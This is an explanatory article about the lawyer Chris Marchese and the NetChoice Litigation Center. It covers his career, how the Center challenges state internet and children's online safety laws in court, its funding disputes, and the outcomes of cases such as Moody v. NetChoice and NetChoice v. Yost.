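# Chris Marchese and the NetChoice Litigation Center

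## Who is Chris Marchese, and what is NetChoice?

Chris Marchese is a lawyer in Washington, D.C., who founded the NetChoice Litigation Center, the arm of the trade association NetChoice that challenges state internet laws in court. A trade association is a group that companies in one industry fund to lobby, and sometimes sue, on their behalf. Marchese joined NetChoice in 2019, launched the Center in March 2023 and directed it. In 2026 NetChoice promoted Marchese to Vice President of Litigation and Legal Strategy, the title listed on its *Chris Marchese* staff page in late August. Paul Taske now directs the Center.

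### NetChoice and its members

NetChoice dates from March 2001. According to its *About Us* page, it began as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce, and its mission is still to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". It is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations pay no income tax on their dues, may lobby as their main activity, and need not tell the public who gave how much. NetChoice litigates under the name of a limited liability company, NetChoice, LLC, which appears on the Supreme Court docket for *No. 22-277*, the Florida case that reached the justices in 2024.

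NetChoice's revenue in 2024 was about $22.6 million, and its expenses were about $21.5 million. Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group hostile to the big technology companies, cites Bloomberg as reporting that NetChoice grew from just over $3 million in 2020 to $34 million in 2022. If those figures are also for revenue, NetChoice's income fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024.

NetChoice listed about 35 members in January 2026, several of them brands of the travel company Expedia. Members include Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Amazon, Netflix, Snap, Discord, Nextdoor, X and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). The list also includes companies far from social media and AI, such as Airbnb, eBay, Etsy, Lyft, PayPal, the ticket reseller StubHub, the self-driving car company Waymo and the bank JP Morgan Chase. TikTok joined in the same year as Marchese and left in May 2024.

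That spread of members helps explain why NetChoice's older causes were so varied. It testified against new taxes on online travel booking, worked on ticket-transfer laws in Virginia and campaigned for tax rules that suit large data centers. It was also suing states long before Marchese arrived. By its own account, NetChoice sued Maine over a law restricting how minors may use online services and won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. Later it sued South Dakota, Massachusetts, Wyoming, Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee over laws that made out-of-state sellers collect sales tax. After 2019, more of the association's work went through the courts, and by September 2024 LexisNexis (2024) was calling NetChoice the technology industry's "chief litigator". Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* (2025) described it as the legal lobby for Silicon Valley's biggest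 companies.

### The law behind the lawsuits

Most of the recent suits rest on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech. It binds government at every level, including the states, but not private companies. If Facebook deletes a post, the user therefore has no First Amendment claim against Meta. But if a state orders Meta to restore the post, Meta may well have a claim against the state, because a platform's choice of what to carry, remove, rank or promote, which lawyers call editorial discretion, can count as protected speech.

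Some people are uncomfortable with this distinction when the private company is as large as Meta. The Supreme Court heard NetChoice's challenges to Florida and Texas laws on content moderation in February 2024. According to First Amendment Watch, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether "content moderation" was just a euphemism for censorship. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected to calling a private business's decisions censorship, and said that "Orwellian" made him think of the state rather than private people.

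NetChoice usually asks a judge for an injunction, a court order that in these cases forbids state officials to enforce a law. A preliminary injunction blocks the law while the case is decided, which can take years. To get one, NetChoice has to show, among other things, that it will probably win the case. A permanent injunction comes with the final judgment and blocks the law for good unless a higher court reverses it. News reports often call either one a win, though only a permanent injunction settles the case in that court.

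NetChoice also files amicus briefs in cases it did not bring. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, usually to tell the judges how a ruling would affect people outside it. Big cases draw many of these briefs, and the Supreme Court's docket for the Florida suit includes ones from a law professor, a media lawyers' group and several think tanks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed one on NetChoice's side in December 2023, according to its page *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC; NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton*. The Chamber urged the justices to hold that government may not control the editorial judgments of private platforms.

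In September 2023 NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, filed an amicus brief in a federal appeals court in New York (NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, 2023). They supported the law professor Eugene Volokh and two online platforms, Rumble Canada and Locals Technology, who had won against New York's attorney general in the trial court. Marchese is one of four NetChoice lawyers listed on the brief's cover. His colleague Nicole Saad Bembridge was counsel of record, the lawyer who answers to the court for the filing.

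### Education and first jobs

Nearly everything on the public record about Marchese's life before 2019 comes from short biographies, most of them on NetChoice's own website. Those published elsewhere are hardly more independent. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, has a *Chris Marchese* page with almost the same text as NetChoice's, and a notice that such text usually comes directly from the person and that the Society does not edit it. The biographies may therefore agree only because text was copied from one to another. The only year they give is 2019, when Marchese joined NetChoice, and they do not date his two degrees or any earlier job.

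Marchese earned a bachelor's degree in history and political science at Boston College, where, according to two press profiles, Marchese became interested in free speech. In *Privacy Corner*, a profile for the regulatory newsletter FTCWatch, Hughes (2025) writes that Marchese took free speech protections for granted until "bureaucratic policies at Boston College lit a fire". The legal news service Law360 similarly reports, in *BigTech's Chosen Litigation Chief Believes In The Cause*, that Marchese realised in college how precious such rights are. The Law360 profile is undated but is probably from 2023, because it mentions that Marchese had been at NetChoice for four years.

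Boston College is a private university, so this is a slightly odd origin for a First Amendment lawyer. The First Amendment does not restrict a private college's speech rules any more than it restricts Facebook's. Marchese's later work defends the right of private companies to set rules for speech on their own property, and on that view Boston College was within its constitutional rights too. A person can dislike how a private institution treats speech and still think the government should stay out of it. But the anecdote explains a general concern for free speech better than it explains the legal position he later argued.

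It does fit the next item in the biographies, a job as communications assistant at the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE). FIRE became known for defending students and professors against campus speech codes, at private universities as well as public ones. In 2022 it widened its scope and replaced "Education" in its name with "Expression". The biographies seem to list Marchese's latest jobs first, and FIRE comes last, so it was probably the earliest.

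Marchese has a law degree from George Mason University, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington. Its law school has been named after Antonin Scalia, the conservative Supreme Court justice, since 2016. Earlier graduates also use the new name, so it doesn't show when Marchese earned the degree. A 2022 conference biography says Marchese graduated cum laude (with honours) from both institutions, but NetChoice's current page doesn't mention the honours.

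The biographies next list two Senate law clerk posts for Marchese. One was with the Judiciary Committee, which handles judicial nominations and much constitutional and antitrust legislation. The other was with the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigates misconduct in government and business and can compel witnesses to testify. Law clerks to Senate committees do legal research for members and staff. The job is different from a clerkship with a judge, which none of the biographies mentions.

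Before joining NetChoice, Marchese worked at the US Chamber of Commerce's Litigation Center, which sues government agencies and files amicus briefs on behalf of business in general. The 2022 biography lists the job as law clerk, a junior position, while later versions describe it only as having "worked at" the center. The job gave Marchese inside experience of a business association with a permanent legal arm. Four years later, NetChoice got a similar arm with nearly the same name. The resemblance is strong, but nobody involved seems to have said in print that the Chamber's center was the model.

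### Counsel, 2019 to 2023

Marchese's earliest recorded title at NetChoice is Counsel, in the 2022 biography. NetChoice's pages do not give Marchese's starting title in 2019, but Law360 describes the first four years as work "as in-house counsel," which suggests that the title was the same or similar.

The job in those years was partly policy analysis. Marchese followed bills in Congress and the state legislatures, above all proposals to amend Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The other main subject was antitrust enforcement. In a disclosure filed in April 2020, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2020), NetChoice reported lobbying to keep the existing rule, under which an online intermediary is liable only for content that it helped to create, and lobbying on the "antitrust investigation of NetChoice member companies".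 The lobbyists named are NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, its lawyer Carl Szabo and Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, but not Marchese. The disclosure rules cover only people who spend a good part of their time lobbying, so Marchese may still have attended occasional meetings on Capitol Hill, but the absence suggests that Marchese's work was mostly legal.

By 2022, managing NetChoice's lawsuits against Florida, Texas and Maryland had become a larger part of Marchese's job. The Florida and Texas suits challenged state laws that limited how large platforms moderate content, and both later reached the Supreme Court. The Maryland suit challenged a state tax on digital advertising, which NetChoice's history calls a "Digital Sales Tax" and describes as discrimination against internet commerce. Marchese was doing this work before the Center existed, with a junior-sounding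 title and no department.

Marchese also teaches part-time at the Antonin Scalia Law School as an adjunct professor. The 2022 biography mentions the post, as do later ones on NetChoice's site, without naming the course.

### From director to vice president

Marchese became director when NetChoice launched the Litigation Center in 2023. The launch announcement introduced him as Litigation Center Director, overseeing the association's state and federal legal work. Reporters used both "director of litigation" and "director of the litigation center" for what was plainly the same job, as the quotations collected on The Washington Times' *Chris Marchese* page show.

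In the summer of 2025, NetChoice promoted Taske from associate director of the Center to co-director, and its announcement gave Marchese the same title. The announcement is undated, but it appears directly above a statement from the week of Independence Day on NetChoice's *Press Statements* list, which puts it in early July. In mid-March 2026, NetChoice's *Chris Marchese* page still listed him as "Founder & Co-Director".

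The exact date of Marchese's promotion to vice president is also unknown. NetChoice had announced it online by 25 June 2026, and if the staff page was up to date in March, the promotion came in the roughly three months between. The page may have been out of date, though, because NetChoice does not revise it very carefully. Both the March and August versions say Marchese manages "ten active lawsuits", while the figure in the promotion announcement is 25.

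In that announcement DelBianco offered customary praise, crediting Marchese with building the litigation program "into a national force". Marchese is to set up advisory councils that bring together member companies, outside lawyers, startups and other experts on new legal questions, including artificial intelligence and platform design. NetChoice also praises Marchese for deepening its contacts with West Coast investors and technology leaders, widening its presence abroad, and helping to "connect litigation strategy with membership growth". This work goes well beyond drafting briefs. NetChoice presents the lawsuits partly as a reason for companies to join, and the new post as one that deals with members as much as with judges.

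Taske took over running the cases day to day. By July 2026, NetChoice's *Paul Taske* page listed him as director rather than co-director. Marchese was by then working in his new role. In a mid-2026 NetChoice announcement, he welcomed the appellate lawyer Corbin Barthold to the Center as a senior litigation fellow.

In August 2026, the team list on NetChoice's About Us page included Taske, Barthold and three other vice presidents or directors of policy and government affairs, but not Marchese. NetChoice gave no explanation. Marchese's page on the site still gave his title as vice president late that month, so the omission may just be another lapse in upkeep.

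## How does the Litigation Center work, and who pays for it?

### Launch and growth

NetChoice opened the Litigation Center on 21 March 2023, when Congress had passed few new rules for internet companies and the states were writing their own. NetChoice said in its launch statement that the battle over technology had "shifted to the legal system" because politicians were passing laws that violated Americans' freedoms online. Marchese gave the same reason in an interview for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NetChoice launches new litigation center*, adding that the attacks came "from every corner of this country". The article describes the Center as modelled on the litigation arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, where Marchese had once worked. It gives no source for the comparison, but the two centers do the same main jobs.

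NetChoice planned for the Center to do more than handle NetChoice's own lawsuits. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the Center would coordinate suits and briefs across the industry, on antitrust as well as social media laws. It would also track new local laws, run programs for lawyers and collect legal analysis favourable to technology companies.

Nicole Saad Bembridge, who had worked on amicus briefs at the libertarian Cato Institute, became associate director under Marchese. The launch statement also listed Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, as part of the team. NetChoice planned to hire another lawyer within weeks.

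NetChoice had four active federal lawsuits when the center launched. The statement doesn't name them, but three must have been the suits against Florida, Texas and California. The fourth was probably the suit over Maryland's advertising tax.

In *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States*, Clark (2024) counted ten suits filed over the few years before September 2024, with temporary injunctions in nine. In its 2026 announcement of Marchese's promotion, NetChoice claimed 25 active cases and said it had quadrupled its output of amicus briefs since the launch. The announcement doesn't list the cases, so it is unclear whether NetChoice counts an appeal separately from the original suit. Marchese's NetChoice staff page gives a figure of ten, which matches Clark's count and so may date from 2024.

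Paul Taske, a former attorney at the Supreme Court of Ohio, took on much of this work. According to a biography from his time as co-director, he was responsible for NetChoice's active litigation and amicus briefs. But outside firms do much of the courtroom work. Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general in private practice, argued the Florida and Texas cases at the Supreme Court. When NetChoice sued South Carolina in 2026, the complaint listed six lawyers from Lehotsky Keller Cohn, three from Wyche, a local firm, and none from NetChoice. On its page about that case, NetChoice (2026) lists Taske as the team member. The in-house lawyers seem to direct the cases and explain them in public, while the outside lawyers write the filings and argue in court.

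### From bill to lawsuit

NetChoice usually starts by lobbying against a bill and sometimes asks the governor for a veto, as it did in Arkansas in 2023. In Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation*, the reporter Isaiah Poritz says NetChoice sues when lobbying doesn't stop a law.

The Litigation Center tries to file before a law takes effect, because NetChoice's members would otherwise have to rebuild their services or risk penalties. In Ohio, it sued ten days before a parental consent law was due to start in January 2024. The defendant is usually the state's attorney general, which is why so many of the cases bear names such as Moody, Paxton and Bonta. Private parties generally cannot sue a state itself in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, they can ask a judge to stop the official who would enforce an unconstitutional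 law.

NetChoice doesn't run a social network, so it challenges laws regulating social networks through associational standing, the right of an association to sue on behalf of its members. Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), at least one member must be able to sue in its own right, the suit must fit the association's purpose, and the court must be able to decide the case without the members taking part individually.

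The last condition is easy to meet when the argument is about what a law means, but harder when the answer depends on how one company's algorithm works. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that NetChoice lacked standing to bring a claim of the second kind against California. That November, Meta, Google and TikTok each filed its own suit against California's attorney general.

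NetChoice also has to decide how much of the law to attack. It can argue that the law is invalid in all or most of its applications (a facial challenge) or only for a particular party or activity (an as-applied challenge). A facial challenge can block more of the law but is harder to win, especially since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the Florida and Texas cases. The justices told the lower courts to consider everything those laws might cover, including services such as email and payment apps that the parties had barely discussed.

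NetChoice therefore often brings both kinds of challenge. Falling back on the narrower one can leave other companies unprotected. In Mississippi, a judge's preliminary injunction protected only eight companies, according to MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*. TikTok, which was not a member at the time, would have had to fight the law itself. Injunctions limited to members give companies a good reason to join, which may be part of what NetChoice means when it credits Marchese with connecting litigation to membership growth. By February 2026, NetChoice was again listing TikTok among its members in court.

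NetChoice then asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers NetChoice's chances of winning, whether its members will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and whether an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so these motions mostly depend on who will probably win the case. In October 2026, for instance, an appeals court lifted an injunction against a Georgia law because NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

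### Why the level of scrutiny matters

The likely winner often depends on which constitutional test the judge applies. If a law targets speech because of its content, the judge applies strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that burdens speech without targeting its content gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

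Suppose a state wants to stop children from scrolling compulsively. Hardly anyone disputes that protecting children is a compelling interest, so the argument is about the means. Under strict scrutiny, NetChoice can point to parental controls, voluntary filters or public education, and the state has to show that none of these would work. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state doesn't have to choose the method that restricts speech least, as long as its method isn't far too broad. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and upheld it.

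Both sides therefore argue hard over whether a law is about content at all. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that most major challenges to children's online safety laws now rest on two theories. One is that a duty to prevent harm is really a restriction on content and therefore calls for strict scrutiny. The other is that terms such as "compulsive usage" are too vague for a business to know what the law forbids.

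### An example: NetChoice v. Wilson

NetChoice used both theories against South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act. The law took effect as soon as Governor Henry McMaster signed it on 5 February 2026, so NetChoice could not sue beforehand, as it usually does. It sued the attorney general, Alan Wilson, four days later. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* has 69 pages and ten counts, each brought both facially and as applied.

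NetChoice invokes the rights of its members and their users, both adults and minors. It names more than a dozen members that the law covers, including Meta, Google, Amazon, Netflix, Reddit and the language-learning company Duolingo. No user is a plaintiff, but NetChoice cites a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court let booksellers assert their customers' First Amendment rights.

NetChoice's main target is the law's requirement that online services use "reasonable care" in their design and operation, and in handling minors' data, to prevent listed harms, including compulsive use, severe emotional distress, identity theft and discrimination. NetChoice argues that companies cannot judge most of these harms without judging content. It says nobody would scroll compulsively through dictionary text, while an online reading group on Anne Frank's diary would certainly cause some distress. It also argues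 that a clause letting minors deliberately search for any content would be unnecessary if the duty did not otherwise restrict content.

This argument is stronger for some parts of the law than for others. Whether a post causes emotional distress depends on what it says. But autoplay works the same way for algebra lessons and violent films, so a state can reasonably call it a design feature. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2025, when it blocked a comparable California law's restriction on showing minors "like" counts but let most of the law stand. NetChoice quotes the part of the ruling about like counts in its complaint.

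NetChoice attacks four other sets of rules:

- **Recommendations:** Services must let every user turn off personalised recommendations, and must turn them off by default for known minors. NetChoice says that choosing and ranking posts is editorial discretion.
- **Design tools:** Services must offer tools to disable features such as autoplay and like counts, with the restrictions on by default for known minors. NetChoice says the choice of features is also protected expression.
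- **Advertising:** Services may not facilitate advertisements to known minors for products such as alcohol, tobacco and gambling. NetChoice says this makes them liable for other people's advertisements, which Section 230 forbids.
- **Audits:** Services must publish an outside auditor's report on how they treat minors, and the attorney general must post it online. NetChoice calls this compelled speech, meaning speech that government forces a private party to make.

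The remaining counts go beyond free speech. NetChoice argues that the law conflicts with the federal children's privacy statute, which covers only children under 13, and that it burdens commerce between states. It also objects to the immediate start date, because most services would need at least six months to comply. The penalties make that more serious because companies face triple damages, and their officers and employees can be personally liable for wilful violations.

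NetChoice asks the court to declare the whole law unlawful and to stop Wilson from enforcing the challenged parts against anyone. If the court refuses, NetChoice asks it to protect at least NetChoice's own members. It also wants the state to pay its legal fees.

NetChoice asked for a preliminary injunction on 9 March. McMaster and Wilson opposed it on 6 April in their *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), after the governor had joined the case as a defendant. A week later the privacy group EPIC backed the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant* (2026). EPIC doesn't consistently support either side, since it had opposed the Texas and Florida content moderation laws, according to Marketplace. NetChoice (2026) filed its reply on 20 April.

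By June, McMaster had signed a second law, which removes autoplay, infinite scrolling and like counts from the accounts of users under 16 (Hyslip, 2026, *South Carolina Bans Addictive Social Media Features for Users Under 16*). The February complaint doesn't cover the second law. States can pass new laws faster than courts can rule on old ones, which helps explain why the Center's caseload grew so quickly.

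### Who pays?

NetChoice's member companies fund the association, and the association pays for the Center. The members' dues are not public, so outsiders can't tell which companies pay most of the cost. States sometimes pay too, because federal law lets a court order the losing side in a civil rights case to cover the winner's legal fees. Since the Supreme Court decided *Lackey v. Stinnie* in 2025, winning a preliminary injunction alone is not enough to recover those fees.

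Critics say NetChoice's biggest members are buying lawsuits. When NetChoice sued over Maryland's children's online safety law in February 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the suit was "bought and paid for by Meta, Google, X, Snap, and Amazon". Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), a guide to how progressives should talk about these cases, makes a similar charge. The companies openly help fund an association that sues on their behalf. But The Tech Oversight Project gives no evidence that these five companies ordered or specially financed the Maryland suit, and the claim is hard to prove or disprove because NetChoice's dues are secret.

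A better-documented criticism concerns NetChoice's funding of groups that file briefs on its side. The Intercept's *The Gaping Hole in Supreme Court Rules for Tracking Links Between Litigants* (2024) found that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organisations that supported its arguments in the Florida and Texas cases. In 2022 it gave $450,000 to TechFreedom, a technology think tank, and $150,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets. It also gave smaller grants to groups including the Goldwater Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. None of these groups mentioned the money in their Supreme Court briefs.

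The groups probably didn't have to disclose the grants, because the Court's rule covers only money meant to pay for preparing or submitting a particular brief, and NetChoice's two largest grants were for "general operations". Krista Chavez, a NetChoice spokesperson, told The Intercept that NetChoice gave the groups no funding for amicus briefs, only "general support with no strings attached". Ari Cohn of TechFreedom said the group follows the Court's rules and that "nobody may purchase our opinions or legal positions".

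Both replies may be true. NetChoice could well have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with it, and the grants don't show that any group changed its position. The grants also don't account for most of the support, since NetChoice counted 44 friendly briefs from 127 signatories. But a judge who reads a think tank's brief as an independent view would want to know that one of the parties had given it $450,000. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed making groups that file briefs disclose large contributions from the past year. His proposal might still have missed some of these grants, because TechFreedom received its money in 2022 and filed its Supreme Court brief in December 2023.

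Marchese does not seem to have answered either criticism directly. His closest remark on record came at the launch, a year before The Intercept's report, when he told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, "Industry has to have a consistent voice." On that view, the Center speaks for an industry rather than for Meta or Google. The South Carolina complaint gives this some support, because it names as a member Dreamwidth, a small blogging site that decided in 2025 to block visitors from Mississippi rather than risk liability under that state's law. Dreamwidth probably can't afford to sue on its own, the way Meta and Google did in California.

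## What has the Center won and lost in court?

In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia blocked the state's law on minors and the internet, noting that NetChoice had challenged at least eight other states' laws on the subject and that courts had blocked nearly all of them. An appeals court lifted the Georgia injunction in October 2026. In several cases, NetChoice has similarly won quickly before a trial judge, usually by getting a preliminary injunction, and then had much more difficulty on appeal.

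NetChoice filed four suits before the Litigation Center opened, three in 2021 (Florida, Texas and Maryland) and one in 2022 (California). It won its first injunctions against Florida and Texas more than a year before the opening. The table gives the latest known status of the main cases with a ruling.

| Kind of law | State | Suit filed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Florida (SB 7072) | 2021 | Preliminary injunction; judge ordered a trial, June 2026 |
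| Content moderation | Texas (HB 20) | 2021 | Preliminary injunction; back in the lower courts since 2024 |
| Age checks and parental consent | Arkansas (Act 689) | 2023 | Permanent injunction, March 2025 |
| Age checks and parental consent | Ohio | 2024 | Loss on appeal, June 2026; law still blocked during a stay |
| Age checks and parental consent | Mississippi | 2024 | Supreme Court let the state enforce the law, August 2025 |
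| Age checks and parental consent | Tennessee | 2024 | Win on appeal, 2026, after a trial judge refused an injunction |
| Age checks and parental consent | Florida (HB 3) | 2024 | Loss on appeal, October 2026 |
| Age checks and parental consent | Georgia | 2025 | Loss on appeal, October 2026 |
| Age checks and parental consent | Louisiana | 2025 | Permanent injunction, December 2025 |
| Time limits for minors | Virginia | 2025 | Preliminary injunction, February 2026; state appealed |
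| Feeds and design | Texas (HB 18) | 2024 | Injunction against the central requirement, upheld on appeal |
| Feeds and design | California (SB 976) | 2024 | Mostly a loss on appeal, September 2025 |
| Warning labels | Colorado | 2025 | Preliminary injunction, November 2025 |

### Content moderation: Moody v. NetChoice

Florida and Texas passed their content moderation laws in 2021, a few months after the largest platforms suspended Donald Trump. Florida's law, SB 7072, prohibits large platforms from banning political candidates and requires them to apply their rules consistently. Texas's HB 20 prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they express. Both laws also require platforms to explain their decisions to the users affected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which sued alongside NetChoice,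 calls them "must-carry" statutes.

Trial judges blocked the Florida and Texas laws before the end of 2021, but the appeals courts then disagreed. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida injunction in place because it saw moderation as editorial judgment. That September, in the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit held that the platforms were censoring other people rather than speaking themselves.

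Texas had a serious argument that a platform is like a phone company carrying calls, since it carries billions of posts that none of its employees have read. It is also a little awkward for a company to rely on Section 230 when sued over users' posts and then claim the collection of posts as its own speech.

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together on 1 July 2024, as *Moody v. NetChoice*. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the Fifth Circuit's view. She relied on cases in which the Court had protected a newspaper that refused to print a candidate's reply and parade organisers who turned away a group. She reasoned that someone who compiles other people's speech expresses something by leaving items out, even if they leave out very little. A state therefore can't interfere with Facebook's main feed just because it wants a different balance of views there.

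But all nine justices voted to vacate both appeals rulings, including the one NetChoice had won. The lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds of the biggest platforms. Because these were facial challenges, the courts now had to weigh the laws' unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones. The injunctions stayed in place in the meantime.

On its *Litigation Center* page, NetChoice describes the decision as a win on its core First Amendment arguments. That is fair as to the principle, but states have used the decision's requirements for facial challenges against NetChoice in many later cases.

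The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that an algorithm that just shows people what they seem to like might not express anyone's view. She had the same doubt about a platform that leaves an AI system to decide which posts are hateful. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result and thought the majority should not have discussed the merits.

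When Florida's case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had issued the original injunction, the state argued that algorithms choose most of what users see, without human involvement. Masnick and Gellis quote Hinkle's answer in *ccia*, a page of posts from the technology blog Techdirt. He found that people write the content standards and build the algorithms that apply them, and that the evidence showed this for all six platforms NetChoice and CCIA had focused on. He concluded that the First Amendment therefore covers "mixed curation", in which human judgment and algorithms both shape a feed.

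In the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (18 June 2026), Hinkle wrote that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks show "rather clearly" that the law is based on viewpoint. One provision forbids platforms from ranking posts by or about candidates above or below other posts. Hinkle called this impossible to obey, since every feed puts something first.

Even so, he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he sent it to a September bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury. The court had earlier set 8 September as the start date, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*. NetChoice presented the order as a defeat for Florida in *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072*, though the judge had denied NetChoice's request for summary judgment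 as well as Florida's. NetChoice still had only a preliminary injunction five years after suing.

### Parental consent: NetChoice v. Yost

On the day of Hinkle's order, NetChoice lost a permanent injunction in Ohio. The Ohio law covers sites that target children under 16, or can reasonably be expected to attract them, and that let people socialise, build a profile, list their contacts and post. These sites must get a parent's verifiable consent before a child opens an account. A company that doesn't faces daily fines, which rise to as much as $10,000 after 90 days.

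NetChoice sued on 5 January 2024, and Judge Algenon Marbley issued a temporary restraining order three days later. A preliminary injunction followed on 12 February, according to NetChoice's timeline. Both sides then agreed to skip discovery, when each side demands evidence from the other, and asked for a final ruling. On 16 April 2025 Marbley held that the law failed strict scrutiny and was too vague, and blocked it permanently.

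Ohio appealed to the Sixth Circuit and won 2–1 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz each wrote a separate opinion, and they agreed on little.

Eric Clay and Alice Batchelder held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users, because the companies' interests conflict with those of the users. Clay pointed to a study estimating that six platforms earn about $11 billion from advertising to American minors. He doubted that companies earning that much would argue for what a well-informed child would want. Kevin Ritz, dissenting, thought the profit motive made the companies better advocates for minors' access to the platforms. He cited a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let an alcohol seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy from it, even though drinking could plainly harm them.

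On free speech, Clay agreed with NetChoice that the law burdens speech according to its content. It requires officials to consider a site's subject matter and whether its celebrities appeal to children, and it exempts comment sections on established news sites. Strict scrutiny therefore applies. Laws rarely survive that test, but Clay thought Ohio's did. He thought Ohio had shown a plausible link between social media and serious harms such as depression, and that a parent's involvement is itself a remedy when the danger comes from unsupervised use.

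Ritz agreed that strict scrutiny applies but thought the law failed it. A parent consents once, and the child can then use the site without further oversight. If social media is as dangerous as Ohio believes, he argued, getting permission once is a poor way to deal with sleeplessness, bullying or compulsive use. He relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011.

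Batchelder ruled against NetChoice because it had not done the full comparison that *Moody* requires. She didn't decide whether the law survives scrutiny. NetChoice had saved time by agreeing to skip discovery, but that left it with little evidence in the record for the comparison.

So two of the three judges thought strict scrutiny applied, and only one thought the law could survive it. The judges agreed only that NetChoice can't speak for minors in this case and that it had failed to prove the law invalid on its face. The Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) describes a much broader agreement, that parents should have a say in what children see.

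The decision drew criticism from writers who favour broad speech rights. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute argued for reversal in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026). In *netchoice*, on Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis accuse the court of falling for a moral panic and ignoring contrary evidence. Their accusation goes too far. Judge Clay acknowledged that most of the evidence shows only correlation and that some young people benefit from social media. Judge Batchelder cited research on Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges, which found that depression rose 9% over its baseline and anxiety 12%, but she also quoted another study that found "considerable uncertainty" about the subject.

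In early August the Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). On 17 August the same three judges granted a stay in an order, *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026). The stay keeps their decision from taking effect while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, so Ohio still can't enforce the law. In late October, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) described NetChoice's petition as upcoming.

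### Similar laws in other states

Florida's HB 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. That November, an Eleventh Circuit order written by Judge Branch let Florida enforce it during the appeal (*Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, 2025). Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" (CBS News). She was particularly worried that adults would have to identify themselves before speaking on political, religious or family matters.

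On 14 October 2026, a different panel ruled unanimously for Florida. According to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom reasoned that HB 3 applies regardless of what people discuss on a platform and is as likely to affect Truth Social, Trump's network, as Instagram. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*, reports that the judges thought HB 3 would probably pass this test because it covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scroll.

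Florida has probably found the best defence of any state. Its law defines the platforms it covers by how they work and how long children spend on them, whereas Ohio's list of child-friendly subjects and its exemption for news sites led two judges to apply strict scrutiny. Other states have reason to copy Florida's approach. The State of Utah (2025) had already filed a brief supporting Florida, along with 26 other states and the District of Columbia. But the ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, and the case now returns to the trial court.

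The next day Newsom wrote the opinion against NetChoice in the Georgia case, over a law that requires age checks for everyone and parental consent for users under 16. NetChoice had named nine members that the law covers but had not provided a full list or described the other sites affected. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that his court had learned the lesson of *Moody* "the hard way". Newsom had written the 2022 opinion in NetChoice's favour that the Supreme Court vacated, so it's hard to attribute his two later rulings to hostility towards platforms.

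He also rejected two narrower objections. The trial judge had found the law's age-check standard too vague, but NetChoice had never made that claim. And Section 230 did not protect targeted advertising, because Georgia was regulating the platforms' own conduct in using children's data.

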